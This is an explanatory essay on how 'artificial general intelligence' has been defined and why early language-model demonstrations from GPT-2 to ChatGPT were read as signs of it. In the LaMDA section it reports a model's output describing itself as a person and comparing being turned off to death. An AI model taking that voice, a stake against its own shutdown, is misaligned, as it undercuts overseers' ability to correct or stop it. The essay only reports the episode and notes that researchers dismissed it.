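# Why early language model demonstrations were read as artificial general intelligence, and how that reading has changed

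## What artificial general intelligence meant, and why language models raised the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad intellectual ability comparable to a human's. People disagree about how broad and how capable the machine has to be. This disagreement hardly mattered for decades, because no machine came close. It began to matter around 2019, when large language models started doing things that many people had expected only from AGI. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights) trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text.

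Some observers concluded from these models' outputs that AGI had begun, while others thought the outputs were misleading. The dispute continues. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, president of the AI company OpenAI, said much the same about his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test. It therefore helps to know the definitions of AGI and how much they differ.

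### Narrow AI, and the wish for a word for its opposite

Most AI systems of the twentieth century were narrow, meaning that their makers built or trained each one for a single task or a fixed set of tasks. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University wrote in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules drawn from physicians' knowledge. A doctor answered its questions about a patient's infection, and it recommended antibiotics. It could not give advice on other kinds of medical problems, such as a broken leg. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, largely by searching enormous numbers of possible sequences of moves.

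DeepMind's AlphaGo, by contrast, used neural networks that learned the board game Go from records of human games and from playing against themselves. Between 2015 and 2017 it defeated the world's best players. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* places these wins in a series of AI victories over human champions. But AlphaGo learned only Go and could not play chess, so learning alone did not make a system general.

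Legg and Hutter (2007) argued in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

The founders of the field had wanted a machine with general intelligence like Kasparov's. Wang and Goertzel write in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later volume on the theory of AGI, that early attempts at human-level systems, such as the General Problem Solver and Japan's Fifth Generation project, failed, and that most researchers grew wary and turned to specific problems. Many of them welcomed the change as a gain in rigour. Wang and Goertzel thought that the many results in narrow domains had brought no clear progress toward the original goal. The minority who still pursued that goal wanted a name for it.

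The term AGI implied that other AI research was less worthwhile. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the time, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it was "a pejorative", which split the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time. She added that work on narrow goals such as game playing later helped the whole field. The network design behind today's language models gives her some support, because it came out of work on machine translation, a narrow task.

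### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that machines able to replace people in factories and armies would set off unstable arms races. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean machines that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind.

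Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". In MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalled worrying that this was too edgy, because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Who coined the term “AGI”?* gives Goertzel's two objections to the existing term "strong AI": it implied that all other AI was weak, which seemed unfair to Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's paper, which Goertzel learned of only years later.

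In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a 2006 book whose chapters mostly date from 2002 and 2003, Pennachin and Goertzel describe the goal as software that can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains" and that controls itself, with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". Much of their list of requirements concerns learning. The system should learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and get better at new types of problem as it meets more of them.

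They also conceded that human intelligence "is not all that general". For instance, people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is set in a familiar social situation. So "general" was a relative term from the beginning, and nobody involved was promising a machine that could do everything.

### Three families of definition

**Matching people across intellectual tasks.** The commonest kind of definition compares the machine with a human. METR's *AGI*, a brief by a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, puts the common version as a system that matches or exceeds human-level ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Everything then depends on which tasks and which humans. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare and also grease a car, and one later proposal was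 that a machine should walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. (The Turing test, which asks only for conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's, is older than either.)

When robots proved slow to improve, people dropped physical tasks such as driving a car and making coffee from the definition of artificial general intelligence. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the definition narrowed from any task a human can do, to tasks a human can do at a computer, to the economically valuable part of those. These changes made the standard easier for machines to meet, although enthusiasts often complain that critics keep making it harder.

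**Achieving goals in many environments.** Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply equally to a human, a dog or a program. They collected definitions by psychologists and others and boiled them down to one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned the sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

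- **π** (pi) is the agent. It can be any rule that takes everything the agent has observed, done and received so far and gives its next action.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a job. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
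- **V** is the total reward that this agent can expect to collect in this environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- **2 to the power −K(μ)** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- **Σ** means "add up over all the environments", and **Υ** (upsilon) is the resulting score.

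An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024. If describing chess took 500 bits (an invented figure), perfect chess would add less than one part in 10¹⁵⁰ to the score, and Deep Blue would score almost nothing beyond that. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple program that keeps a table of which action was rewarded after which observation, and usually repeats the best one. The simple program would lose to Deep Blue at chess every time, but it ranks higher because it gets some reward in a vast number of easy environments.

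Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that prefers simple explanations should therefore do well on average, and giving simple environments more weight raises its score.

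*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters because the sum covers infinitely many environments and so needs unequal weights, and different weights could change how the same agents rank.

The formula has two further limits. First, no program can compute K exactly, so nobody can calculate a system's exact score, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that getting from the definition to a practical test is not straightforward. Second, the scale has no point that marks human level, so the formula can show in principle that one agent is more general than another, but not when AGI has arrived. Legg and Hutter were not even sure that a human would score very high, given how much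 of the brain is specialised for human senses.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that needs a person to check each step would not qualify, nor would one that only equals human workers. The definition doesn't mention how the system came to be able to do the work, so it leaves out learning, which Pennachin and Goertzel treated as central. Other definitions go further and use only economic results. METR lists one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires 10% growth in world GDP.

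The same machine can count as AGI under one of these families of definitions and not under another. Suppose a company lists the tasks in a thousand occupations, enough to cover most paid work, and spends years training one system on all of them, with robot bodies for manual work. The resulting system is AGI by OpenAI's definition because it runs unattended and beats human workers at most of these jobs, even though it can learn nothing once training ends.

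If the system is given a newly invented card game that a ten-year-old could learn in five minutes, it plays no better than chance, and it does no better in nearly every other small, unfamiliar environment. Legg and Hutter's formula gives such environments most of the weight, so the system scores badly, perhaps below the program with the table. Under the human-matching definition, the answer depends on whether "cognitive tasks" means only the tasks people already do or also includes learning new ones. Much of the later argument about language models depends on the same choice.

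### Generality, depth and consciousness

Even with a definition of AGI, it is easy to confuse several properties, including breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do) and depth (how well it does each). Musser's September 2026 Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, uses the pocket calculator as an example of superhuman depth with almost no breadth. Goertzel had made the same distinction years earlier, between the generality of an intelligence and its degree, and since 2023 some researchers have graded the two separately.

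Superintelligence means intelligence well above the human level, so the term refers to depth of ability. The early AGI researchers expected it to come after AGI. Recently the two terms have merged in ordinary use. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious. Someone who uses AGI to mean superintelligence will deny that a broad but mediocre system qualifies, but may agree with those who call it AGI about what the system can do.

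Consciousness, meaning having experiences, is another separate matter, and the founding texts disagree about it. Gubrud wrote that AGI systems need not be "conscious", because for his purpose it mattered whether they could replace people. Pennachin and Goertzel included feelings in their description of AGI. None of the three families above requires consciousness.

### How training on one objective produced a system for many tasks

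A language model looks narrow if one considers only its training. The developers split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model reads a stretch of text, such as "The capital of France is", and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that followed and adjusts the model's weights to make that token slightly more likely. It repeats this across an enormous body of text.

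To use the finished model, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. Developers usually add a second round of training, with example answers and human ratings, so that the model follows instructions instead of merely continuing them.

The surprise lay in what people could do with the finished model by choosing the text it starts from. Consider this prompt, which uses a catalogue format invented for the purpose:

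> Frankenstein, Mary Shelley, 1818 → SHELLEY/Frankenstein/18
> Dracula, Bram Stoker, 1897 → STOKER/Dracula/97
> Walden, Henry David Thoreau, 1854 →

A capable model continues with "THOREAU/Walden/54". Nobody trained it on this format, and the prompt doesn't include the rule. The two finished lines make one continuation far more probable than the rest, without changing the model's weights. Doing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. If the three lines are replaced with complaints labelled by department, or English sentences followed by French ones, the same model labels complaints or translates instead. Given a new prompt without the examples, it no longer follows the catalogue format.

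The training text partly explains this. It contains questions followed by answers, articles followed by summaries, and programmers' comments followed by the code they describe. To predict the second half of such pairs well, a network needs something that works, at least roughly, as answering, summarising or programming. The developers' only specified goal was prediction, but grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world help in predicting such varied text. The prompt then determines which of these abilities the network uses. It is harder to say how new a task can be before this stops working, and the catalogue example doesn't settle it, since people reformat lists on the web all the time.

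Deep Blue and AlphaGo could do only what their engineers had built them to do, so "narrow" described both their purpose and their abilities. A language model has one training objective but an open-ended list of uses. Agüera y Arcas judges generality by those uses, so he considers even the first large language models general, though barely articulate. Someone who uses Gubrud's or OpenAI's definition would answer that a model can attempt every task and still be far from able to replace the people who do that work.

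## What was shown and what people said, from GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Between February 2019 and early 2023, AI companies showed the public systems that wrote prose, drew pictures, moved a robot arm and held conversations. Talk of AGI followed most of them, but very few experts said that AGI had arrived. Enthusiastic experts mostly called a system a step towards AGI or said that the way there was now clear. Someone could believe either and still think the system itself was weak.

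### GPT-2, February 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on text from eight million web pages. The sample that got most of the attention began with a human-written opening in which a scientist discovers a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued for nine paragraphs in the style of a science news story. It invented a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, described him climbing a mountain, quoted his opinions on the unicorns' dialect and ended with a suggestion about DNA. OpenAI's blog post *GPT-2* (2019) reprints the story and labels it as taking ten tries.

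The announcement, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), also gave test scores. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, where a reader needs everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 got 70.7% right, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and human scores above 92%. GPT-2 could also translate, summarise and answer questions a little without training for those tasks, though specialised systems did much better. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI withheld the full model at first, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It did not call GPT-2 AGI or a step towards AGI.

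Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, responded to GPT-2 within a week in a post titled "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence". He was impressed that a system trained only to predict text had also learned to translate and summarise. His view drew on a theory, explained in his post "Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?", that the brain is largely a prediction machine and builds a model of the world because the model improves its predictions. Someone who hears chirping, for instance, can better guess what will happen next after forming the concept of a bird. If GPT-2 does the same with text, it differs from people mainly in how well it predicts.

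Alexander did not think GPT-2 predicted very well. Its continuation of a battle from *The Lord of the Rings* had the right characters and suitably heroic speeches, but was inconsistent about whether there were one or two Rings. He compared this to a dream and suggested that a bad prediction machine might just sound like that. When a machine learning researcher objected that GPT-2 only matched patterns and blended up the internet, Alexander replied that people blend up their experience too, just more finely.

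His conclusion therefore depends on the theory. Better predictors should lead to AGI if human thought is mostly prediction, but they may not if people also have something that GPT-2 lacks altogether. *GPT-2* took the second view, arguing that anyone who writes to affect other people needs interests of their own.

Sarah Constantin, another blogger, drew a different lesson from the same samples in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019). She reported that they all looked normal when she skimmed them, but that she noticed errors when she concentrated. The unicorns are named for their "distinctive horn" but have four horns in the next sentence. They may descend from a human and a unicorn, which doesn't explain where unicorns come from. In the Tolkien story, the morning mist clears and day turns to dusk. Some of her acquaintances looked for mistakes in the samples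 and found none.

Constantin concluded that OpenAI had passed "the Turing test against humans on autopilot". She thought that people also talk on autopilot a good deal, so fluent language is weak evidence of whether a speaker can reason. She had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, and most of them could not solve a simple maths problem. Several of her readers replied that they could easily tell how clever someone was from conversation, so her experience may not be typical. The point about skimming is stronger, because anyone can check it against the samples. It counts against people who were impressed by the style, but less against Alexander, whose argument was based on GPT-2 having learned tasks that nobody had trained it to do.

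The main disagreement became whether prediction can amount to understanding. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had told The New Yorker that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disputed this in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), where he gave GPT-2 sentences to finish. Its completion for a person who grew up in Athens was impressive, since it said they spoke fluent Greek, but it said a person from Mykonos spoke Creole and one from Hamburg spoke English. It also gave five as the total when one trophy was added to two on a table.

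Marcus argued that understanding a story means working out what has happened in it, and that people do this even when a sentence surprises them. His examples show that GPT-2 did this badly. They don't refute Sutskever's claim, which was about a perfect predictor that would have to get the trophy example right.

### GPT-3, 2020

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and much the same design. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how well it picked up tasks from the prompt. They gave it an instruction alone, then an instruction with one worked example, then as many examples as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions it had to answer from memory, it scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively. The last score matched or beat those of the best models that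 also answered from memory but had extra training for the task.

Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions of GPT-3 and found that larger models often benefited more from examples. This made GPT-3 look more like a learner than earlier systems. But the researchers left open whether it learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised patterns already seen in training. GPT-3 was still poor at some tasks, such as judging whether one statement follows from another.

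The excitement came in July, when OpenAI let selected people try the model. *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (Heaven, 2020) collected what they made with it. The artist Mario Klingemann gave it a title, the word "It" and the name of the Victorian humorist Jerome K. Jerome, and got back a story about Londoners' interest in Twitter. The web developer Sharif Shameem set it up to write code for web pages and asked for a button that looked like a watermelon. John Carmack, who had programmed the video game *Doom*, wrote that learning that GPT-3 could more or less write code gave him "a slight shiver".

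Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist, went further than most. After using the model to generate songs, guitar tabs, interviews and technical manuals, he wrote in *GPT-3* (2020) that he felt "full AGI might not be too far away". He added that he had picked the best of a few tries for about two thirds of his examples. He was an enthusiastic user who did not study AI for a living, and even he was describing a feeling about the near future.

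Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted, "The GPT-3 hype is way too much." He said the model had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes, and called it "just a very early glimpse" of how AI would change the world. He said this even though OpenAI was about to start selling access to GPT-3 and had a commercial reason to let people stay excited.

#### Chalmers and the "mindless path"

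David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, made the most careful case for connecting GPT-3 with AGI. As one of nine contributors to *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, 2020), he saw "hints of general intelligence" in the model, mainly because of its range. GPT-3 could learn tasks from a few examples, write programs from informal instructions, and play chess and Go, though not especially well.

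One of his examples came from his time as a student in the laboratory of Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The laboratory studied analogy using letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does iijjkk change to?" Melanie Mitchell, another student there, had spent years writing a program called Copycat to solve them. In 2020 she gave the puzzles to GPT-3, which had not been built for them. It did worse than Copycat but still did reasonably well, with answers such as iijjll.

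Chalmers was most interested in "a potential mindless path to artificial general intelligence". He argued that training a language model only involves analysing the statistics of text, but that doing this really well requires some of the capacities that make up general intelligence. He concluded that the training can produce those capacities, at least faintly, although nobody designs them and the procedure involves no understanding. He thought GPT-3 had a few of them, and that the improvement since GPT-2 suggested later models would have more.

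Chalmers also thought that human-level AGI was "probably decades away". He expected language models to run into limits in perception and action, but thought engineers might get around these limits by connecting the models to other systems. Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in the same collection that GPT-3 was "not some kind of human-level AI". After teaching it a rule in a language she had invented, she doubted that anyone could cleanly separate generalising to a new task from recombining old material.

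The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* accepts that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2 and that bigger models would keep getting better at predicting text. But it questions whether the next affordable increase in size would bring the abilities people want from AGI. Those abilities might appear only when prediction is almost perfect, so Chalmers's path could exist but require an impossibly large model. The prediction scores of 2020 could not rule this out, which weakened the argument from the trend.

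#### The rejections

In *GPT-3* (2020), Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, and Massimo Chiriatti of IBM Italy called any reading of the model as the beginning of general AI "uninformed science fiction". They began with the example of a mowed lawn. Nobody can tell from the grass whether a person or a robot mower cut it, and the same is true of who or what answered a question like "what is the capital of France?" But they thought that answers to questions requiring some grasp of meaning could still reveal a machine.

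They then tried three kinds of question. GPT-3 solved x + 4 = 10 but answered 50000 for x + 40000 = 100000. When they asked how many feet fit in a shoe, it replied with irrelevant remarks. When they asked what it thought of Black people, it produced racist comments. They judged GPT-3 to be about as intelligent as an old typewriter, although it wrote better than many people.

Three short tests are weak evidence, and later models have made two of the results out of date. Language models now do far harder mathematics. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people talk with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was human. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. But Floridi and Chiriatti had said in advance that passing such a test would not make a machine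 intelligent. In their view, engineers were learning to solve problems without intelligence, just as a robot can mow a lawn without being like a gardener. Better answers from later models do not weaken that part of their argument, and it is hard to say what answers could.

In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked whether GPT-3 was an important step towards AGI and answered, "We doubt it." In one story they gave it to continue, a thirsty person with a cold pours a little grape juice into some cranberry juice, sniffs it and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In its continuation of another story, a lawyer with stained trousers decides to go to court in a bathing suit.

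When Marcus and Davis reworded the juice question as a multiple-choice item about safe and dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 got it right. An optimist would say that the model had the knowledge all along. Marcus and Davis were not reassured, because a user can't know beforehand which wording will work. They had a fair point about reliability, but it is also hard to call a system simply ignorant if it answers correctly under one wording.

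### DALL-E and DALL-E 2

In January 2021 OpenAI showed DALL-E, a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 trained on captioned pictures. A user typed a description and the model drew it. The favourites were a baby radish in a tutu walking a dog and armchairs shaped like avocados. For most of the published pictures, the model produced 512 images and a second network chose the best 32.

DALL-E impressed people because it sensibly combined things that rarely or never appear together. Its avocado-shaped armchairs had seats, and its radish walking a dog held the lead. To many, this looked like imagination. DALL-E 2 followed in April 2022 with much sharper pictures, including one of an astronaut riding a horse. Altman wrote at the time that most people had expected AI to take over physical work first, then office work, and creative work last if ever, and that the order now seemed reversed.

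The first public discussion of DALL-E was mostly about creativity, illustrators' jobs and faked photographs. When AGI came up, people generally described DALL-E as a sign of progress, not as AGI itself. Early testers soon found that it often confused which object was on top of which, a weakness that researchers later measured in newer image generators.

### Gato and "the game is over"

In May 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented Gato, which it described as a generalist agent. Gato was a single network of about 1.2 billion weights. It converted words, pieces of images, button presses and the movements of a robot's joints into one kind of sequence, and learned to predict what came next. With the same weights it could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind tested it on 604 control tasks, and on more than 450 of them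 it reached at least half of an expert's score.

A technology columnist wrote that Gato made human-level AI look further off than ever. Nando de Freitas, one of the DeepMind researchers behind Gato, replied on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He listed the remaining problems, including making models bigger and safer, improving their memory and adding more kinds of data, and said that solving them would deliver AGI.

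Many people took this to mean that DeepMind had AGI, or nearly had it. De Freitas had said that the remaining problems were engineering problems. When another researcher asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, he answered, "Far still." Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, disagreed that only engineering problems remained. He wrote that machines still lacked a way to learn how the world works, and that enlarging existing models would not be enough.

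Gato's breadth was also limited in kind. It had learned most of its games by imitating recordings of other AI systems, each trained on the game in question. A long list of such tasks shows that one network can hold many skills, but it is little evidence of how the network would handle a task nobody had recorded. The ability to handle unfamiliar tasks matters a great deal under Legg and Hutter's definition.

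### LaMDA and the claim of sentience

A month later The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's conversational language model LaMDA was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences. Lemoine had been testing whether LaMDA would produce hateful language, and had ended up talking with it about religion, rights and its own nature. In the conversations he published, which he and a colleague had edited together from several sessions, LaMDA's output described it as a person and compared being turned off to death.

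Google said its staff had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. It put him on leave and later dismissed him. Most researchers who commented agreed with Google, because LaMDA had learned from an enormous amount of human conversation and could produce what a person might say about dying.

Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was sentient, which is different from claiming that it was AGI, though he often appears in lists of people who thought AGI had arrived. He told the Post that LaMDA seemed to him like a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. Many people would consider such a child sentient, but nobody would expect the child to do most adults' work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who judges generality by a model's uses, wrote in The Economist that same week that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent when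 he used LaMDA. But according to the Post, he had looked into Lemoine's claim of sentience and dismissed it.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The model was a descendant of GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions. It wrote essays, explained jokes, corrected computer code and revised its answers when the user asked. Most of this was new to the public, though not to researchers, and anyone could now try it for free without learning how to construct a prompt. A million people signed up within five days.

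Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left it, wrote that "we are not far from dangerously strong AI". This was one of the stronger reactions from a well-known figure, and it too was about the future. LeCun said that the technology was well put together but not particularly innovative. In a March 2023 essay, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, described it as one of the most important advances he had seen, but wrote that AGI did not exist yet.

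Altman again played down his own product. In December he tweeted that ChatGPT was good enough at some things to create "a misleading impression of greatness", and in January he told an interviewer, "We don't have an actual AGI." Fortune (2023) reported that by June he was calling AI "wildly overhyped in the short term". The best-known claim from researchers that a model showed the beginnings of AGI came in March 2023, when a group at Microsoft wrote of "sparks" of it in GPT-4, the successor to ChatGPT's original model.

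### Researchers who changed their minds

Some established researchers revised their opinions in these years, though Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist who had helped develop neural networks in the 1980s, was more surprised than persuaded. In an article on language models and the "reverse Turing test", first circulated in 2022, he wrote that it was as if a space alien had suddenly appeared and could talk to us in an eerily human way. He was struck by how much clever people disagreed about language models, and compared Lemoine's and Agüera y Arcas's conversations with LaMDA to an interview of GPT-3 by Hofstadter and a colleague.

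Hofstadter asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it gave a time of about eighteen and a half hours. He called such answers "cluelessly clueless". Sejnowski suggested that the models were reflecting the intelligence of the people interviewing them, an idea that *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) calls the mirror hypothesis. If that is right, a conversation is poor evidence of a model's limits or feelings, whether the questions are nonsense like Hofstadter's or solemn like Lemoine's.

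Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, told CBS News in March 2023 that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. In May, after leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he explained his reasons to MIT Technology Review.

For decades Hinton had assumed that the brain learned better than artificial networks, and that making networks more like the brain would improve them. But GPT-4 seemed to contain hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person has, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, so he began to think that artificial networks might learn better. He also pointed out that many copies of a model can learn different things and immediately share what they learn.

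One objection is that a language model reads far more than any person could, so its knowledge may show only how much text it had. Hinton replied that the fair comparison was between a trained model and an adult, both learning something new, and that the model could then also learn from very few examples. Brown and colleagues had measured this ability, called in-context learning, in GPT-3. They had also questioned whether such tasks are really new to the model, and that doubt also applies to Hinton's reply.

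For most of his career, Hofstadter thought that machines might in principle match human intelligence, but only in the very distant future. In an interview published in the summer of 2023, he said that his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected AI to overtake people soon. He described a series of shocks, from chess and Go to machine translation and then language models. GPT-4 also troubled him for a theoretical reason. He had argued in his books that thinking depends on loops, in which a system turns back on itself, but a language model passes signals in only one direction within each prediction step. He had not believed that such a network could produce anything like deep thought.

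He still did not admire the models' writing. That July he published an essay in The Atlantic about a text in which GPT-4, writing in his voice, explained why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found the text vague and pompous, and said its account was nothing like how the book had come about.

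## Why the demonstrations persuaded people

People were impressed by these systems partly because of good evidence of generality, and partly because of things that would have impressed them even if the systems had been much weaker.

### The good evidence

When OpenAI built GPT-2, engineers usually made a system for a language task by training it on thousands of labelled examples of that task. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), the technical paper on GPT-2, described the resulting systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". The two most ambitious attempts to train one system on many language tasks had used only 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and training goal. Radford and colleagues doubted that anyone could add enough tasks by hand to make a general system.

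OpenAI's researchers suspected that ordinary web text already contained examples of tasks such as translation, as when a writer quoted a French phrase and then explained it in English. They tested GPT-2 on CoQA, a series of questions about a passage, without training it for the task. It scored 55 out of 100, which equalled or beat three of four earlier systems that had been trained on more than 127,000 examples.

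The models' ability to do several tasks they had never trained for was probably the best reason to take the demonstrations seriously. A system that can do this has learned something that isn't specific to one task. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay by Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig, uses this ability to distinguish general AI from narrow AI. It classifies a system as narrow if engineers chose all of its tasks in advance, even if there are many of them. But GPT-2 showed only breadth, because it did most of its tasks badly.

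Performance also rose with size. Radford and colleagues trained four versions, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing a passage's last word from a long stretch of earlier text, they scored 46%, 55%, 60% and 63%, from smallest to largest. OpenAI predicted that more data and computing power would bring further gains, and GPT-3's results confirmed this a year later. This is stronger evidence than a single surprising result because OpenAI made the prediction beforehand.

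Trends can stop. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, used to show sponsors that the memory of a $400 iPod had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Brooks (2017) calculated that at that rate it should have reached 160,000 gigabytes ten years later. The best iPod then had 128, because buyers stopped wanting more once a player could hold all their music. Language models kept improving well past GPT-3, but nobody could have been sure of that from four model sizes.

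Some of the improvement also looked more sudden than it was. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, citing work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, describe a test made up only of five-digit sums. Small models get them all wrong, but above a certain size, models get most of them right. If the test includes shorter sums and gives partial credit for correct digits, scores rise gradually with model size.

Finally, later models often fixed the failures that critics had pointed out. GPT-3 could not solve x + 40000 = 100000, but within a few years AI systems were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People who had seen this several times had some reason to discount the next list of failures, but not to ignore it, because developers can fix a published example without fixing the weakness behind it. Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the analogy program Copycat, argues in *Jagged Intelligence*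 (The Yale Review, 2026) that strange failures on easy problems have persisted as models have improved. Researchers have measured some of these failures by altering familiar test questions.

### Selected samples

OpenAI selected the eight main samples in its announcement from about 70 outputs, and it listed how many tries each one took. The unicorn story took ten, while a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each. A school essay on the American Civil War took five, and a story about Miley Cyrus shoplifting took two. The other three, including the Tolkien battle, came out on the first try.

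OpenAI had also chosen which prompts to show, and called this "meta-cherry-picking" in a footnote. It thought the samples were still fairly representative, and estimated that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics and did worse on technical ones.

Choosing the best of several tries can make a model look much more reliable than it is. If a model writes an excellent story 5% of the time, the chance of getting at least one in 25 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. Someone who sees only that story can't tell this model from one that writes well every time.

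One good story in 25 shows that the model can write one, but not that it could work unattended, as OpenAI's definition of AGI requires, because a person had to read the drafts and recognise the good one. Brooks noted that search engines also benefit from human selection, since they offer several results and the user picks the useful one. Selection does not explain GPT-2's test scores, because every answer counted towards them.

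Google's December 2023 video for its Gemini model misled people in a different way. It appeared to show Gemini watching someone draw and handle objects, such as a blue duck, and chatting about them aloud in real time. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Google had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. The YouTube description mentioned only that Google had shortened the outputs and cut the delays. Google's chief executive posted the video on X without that notice, and the post drew more than seven million views, according to Business Insider.

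Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told Fortune (2023) that the video was "completely real" because the prompts and responses were genuine. But someone at Google had picked out the informative frames and written the questions. Gemini seemed to follow the moving scene by itself, which was much of what made it look intelligent. Google explained the method in a blog post published at the same time, but probably far fewer people read it than watched the video. AI assistants that respond to live speech and video have since become ordinary products, so the video misled people more about what Gemini could do in 2023 than about what AI would eventually be able to do.

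### Fluent language

People had been overestimating programs that produce fluent language since the 1960s. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords, swapped pronouns and put the rest into a template. If someone typed "I am unhappy at work", it could print a question about how long they had been unhappy there. When it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on".

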